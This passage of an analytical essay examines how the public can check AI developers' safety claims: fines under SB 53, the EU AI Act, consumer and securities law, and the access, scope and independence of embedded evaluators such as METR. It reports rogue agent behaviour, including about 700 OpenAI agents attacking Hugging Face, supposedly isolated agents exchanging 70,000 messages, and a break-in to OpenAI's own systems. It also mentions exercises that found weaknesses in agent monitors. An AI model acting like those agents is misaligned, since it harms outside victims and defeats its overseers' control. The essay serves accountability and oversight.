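A careless developer could easily fill a page like OpenAI's with minor incidents and leave out the serious ones, but if those incidents had victims, it would risk being exposed by them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September. Any of them could object if the page played down what had happened to them. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, there is no victim to object, so outsiders depend on the developer's honesty or on the law.

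### How large the fines are

Several laws punish developers for false statements. The table compares the penalties with Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The last two rows use invented numbers of violations and shares because those laws set no fixed maximum.

| Law | What it forbids | Who can act | Penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
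|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following one's own safety framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
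| US consumer protection law | Deceiving consumers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order first, then about $53,000 for each breach of it | 33 days, if as severe as Facebook's 2019 penalty |
| State consumer laws | Deceiving consumers | State attorneys general | In California, up to $2,500 per violation | 14 days for a million violations |
| US securities law | Misleading investors about something important | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Mainly investors' losses | 13 days, if 100 million shares each lost $23 |

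A penalty for lying meets Spence's condition well, because a company that tells the truth rarely has to pay it. But the penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from lying. Suppose a false claim about testing is worth $50 million to a careless developer, and there is a 10% chance that somebody proves it false. A $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of lying, while a $2 billion fine adds $200 million. The larger fine would deter this developer even if the chance of proof were only 3%.

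### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the only one of these laws written specifically for public claims about catastrophic AI risk. It turns some voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following the framework. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

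The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers might otherwise say nothing, since even a careful one will sometimes be wrong about a new model. But the exception means the state has to investigate what the developer knew when it made the statement. A developer that never ran a difficult test may find it easier to claim good faith than one that ran the test and ignored the result.

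SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Under the law's narrow definition, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. The reports are confidential, and from 2027 the public will get only an annual summary that doesn't name companies.

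The whistleblower rules may do more than the fines to expose false statements. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe created by the company. Developers can't use contracts to prevent these reports, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on their complaint. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

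These protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. They would therefore probably have been little help to the researcher who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. They also don't cover an engineer who works on the chat product and sees a worrying test result. California's general whistleblower law might protect that engineer, but only for reporting something the engineer reasonably believes is illegal.

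### What developers tell European regulators

The EU AI Act has larger fines, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose them on companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and examine the models. It can fine a developer for refusing, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even through negligence.

The Commission calculates the 3% maximum from the previous year's turnover, so a company that is growing very fast could be fined much less than 3% of its turnover at the time it pays. If its turnover had tripled by then, the maximum would be 1% of current turnover.

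The public rarely sees the statements that these fines apply to. A developer could give the Commission a careful account of its testing and publish a much more flattering one, and the Act's penalty for misleading answers would apply only to what it told the Commission. To make its system card more believable, a developer could publish the document it sent to the Commission, with trade secrets removed. An honest company would risk almost nothing by doing this, while a company that had given two different accounts would reveal the discrepancy.

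### Consumer protection cases

American consumer law covers almost any specific claim that could affect what people buy. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order that forbids the company from repeating the deception, and can seek large fines if the company violates the order. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order about users' privacy.

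In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena lets the FTC compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which ordinary readers can't do. But until the FTC publishes findings, the inquiry reveals little about either company, because regulators would look into such prominent incidents even at a careful developer.

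Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

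These cases concern harm to the people who use a chatbot, so even a judgment against OpenAI would be only indirect evidence about how it tests for biological weapons. But the penalties could be serious, because states can count each misled customer as a separate violation. They could make companies more careful about using the word "safe" in advertisements, but are unlikely to affect a slogan such as "safety is our priority", which courts would probably treat as ordinary boasting.

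### A filing compared with an essay

Companies write differently when they sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Unless the company can show that something else caused their loss, they can recover up to the offering price, $83 a share in Anthropic's case.

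The directors who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they made a reasonable investigation. So lawyers and bankers have money and reputations at stake when they check a filing, while nobody outside the company has the same reason to check a blog post. Investors can also sue over a blog post, but they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

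Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had tried "to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". In its share filing two months later, Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations showed a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position.

The two statements don't contradict each other. The essay describes Anthropic as preferring prudence to profit, which an investor could hardly disprove in court. The filing is more specific, saying that Anthropic might delay a model, but it commits the company to even less because it remains true if Anthropic never delays one. It mainly protects the company from investors who lose money when it does delay a model. Anthropic's lawyers presumably thought such a delay likely enough to mention.

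Lawyers advise companies to list every risk they can think of, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence that it is likely. But saying that something "might" happen can be misleading if it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a filing that described the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when, they said, it already had. So when a filing says that a certain kind of failure could happen, that is some evidence that the company doesn't know of a serious one that already has.

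OpenAI hadn't published a comparable filing by then, although it had reportedly begun preparing to sell shares to the public. The law against deceiving investors also covers private sales, so it already applies to what OpenAI told the people who invested $122 billion in March, though the public can't read most of those statements.

Legal penalties also make honest companies say less. If a careful developer and a careless one both risk a lawsuit for writing "we tested this model for three weeks and found no way to misuse it", lawyers for both may replace it with "we take testing seriously", which doesn't help readers tell the two apart. The specific sentence is much better evidence, because a company that knew it was false would be taking a large risk by publishing it.

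### How much inspectors can see and publish

An inspector can check the claims that remain after legal review, and can also look for things the company never mentioned. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

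OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. The table compares these arrangements with an earlier investigation at OpenAI and with government inspection.

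| Inspector | Access | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | METR, which can assess risks, incidents and practices | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic has given it free use of its models | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 | Three people on site for a total of six days, with over 1,000 transcripts | Both sides agreed on seven questions about one incident | METR took no payment from OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
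| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Depends on each agreement | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | METR's policy is to take no payment | The evaluator, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Whatever each developer agrees to provide, and public models | The institute | Taxpayers | The institute, though it needs developers' goodwill for early access |
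| European Commission | Can demand access, including to source code | The Commission | Taxpayers | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of METR's terms at Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

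Evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, emphasised both. An interview with an Anthropic engineer is much harder for a second evaluator to repeat than a test on a public model.

Only the European Commission can require a developer to show what it would prefer to hide. The others depend partly on the developer's cooperation, although the British institute can also test models that anyone can buy, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

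### What the inspectors found

In their August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that one or two had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

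OpenAI released its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so it might have revealed the scale of the attack anyway. But Wijk and colleagues' investigation had informed OpenAI's report, and OpenAI wrote it knowing that readers could compare it with theirs.

Inspectors have also found problems that the developers seem not to have known about. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic in March 2026, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI in October. They found new weaknesses both times. A company that only wanted to look secure would have little reason to invite outsiders to attack its systems and let them publish that they had succeeded.

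METR's most revealing comparison is between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

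METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it would be hard to call it a lie. But readers would probably have thought the true figure was unlikely to be above two, while Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. A court might well find the sentence reasonable and made in good faith. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the difference without an inspector who could read both versions.

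In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold the company uses as an early warning.

In a separate assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders could see from public scores that models were improving faster, but had no good way to estimate how much of this came from AI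 doing the research.

An inspector's criticism can also lead a company to correct its claims. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report, which relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then wrote an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### Evidence that readers can't see

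Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mostly have to take METR's word for the findings. METR reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up.

The right to redact was also wider than Anthropic's October announcement suggested. METR states that the company could redact any non-public information from the assessment, not just information in a few narrow categories. The work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. The next METR report should make it easier to judge whether the narrower categories have made a difference.

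A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, responded in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

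Anthropic may be right about its competitors, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could ask for the same redactions. METR has reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that something is missing and can ask about it.

A company can also avoid redactions by never putting the evidence in its report. Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. For a separate March review of the risk that models might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) received a document containing five passages that were left out of the public version. The two documents can look equally complete to someone who has only the public versions.

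Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could assess its scientific judgement themselves. Cotra points out that this would also make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. When the evidence is too sensitive to publish, a developer could let a second evaluator examine it separately and report whether it agreed with the first. This second opinion would be most valuable if the developer hadn't chosen the second evaluator.

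### Limits on what inspectors may investigate

A developer can get a misleadingly favourable report from an honest inspector by asking a narrow question. Wijk and colleagues' brief did not include the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated the attack, or what it planned to change. It also did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report, which they didn't see before it came out.

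Those limits were partly practical, since three people had six days. The investigators listed the limits openly, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But someone who heard only that "independent experts investigated the Hugging Face attack" could easily think they had approved OpenAI's response, which nobody had asked them to do.

METR's time at Anthropic was longer but still limited. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees, more than 2,000 for each full-time inspector. With that much staff and time, METR could examine one question thoroughly but not notice everything that goes wrong in the company.

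### Who chooses the inspector

In September, before Anthropic had given METR its new access, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it couldn't be, because it had too few staff, wasn't independent enough, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

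Anthropic's rules exclude evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. METR also seems not to need Anthropic's money, since it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months before August. But evaluators with no financial stake may still favour the company. In the company-valuation experiments, people who were paid a flat fee still favoured their side, and an evaluator who spends months in a developer's office may start to see the people there as colleagues.

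METR's conduct since then is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It reported that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than it could have been, that an early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed, and that most of its best evidence was missing from the published version. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have left these points out, and few people would have noticed.

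The problem of access is harder to solve. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. If METR published something Anthropic considered unfair, Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement. Even an honest evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt on a close call. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, and required the company to publish its reasons for ending it early, would weaken that incentive.

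Being able to choose among evaluators can help a careless developer still more, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that ten evaluators differ in strictness, and that each would approve a careful developer 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time (these figures are invented). If somebody else assigns the evaluator at random, a careful developer is three times as likely to be approved as a careless one, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a developer can sound out all ten and hire the most favourable, and their opinions are independent, a careless developer has a 97% chance of finding one that approves, and the ratio falls to about 1.03.

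Choosing several evaluators in advance and letting them all publish, as OpenAI says it will, makes this harder. But OpenAI still chose all four and agreed on the scope with each. The White House accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors. The European Commission can appoint its own independent experts to examine a model, and the company can't replace them with friendlier ones.
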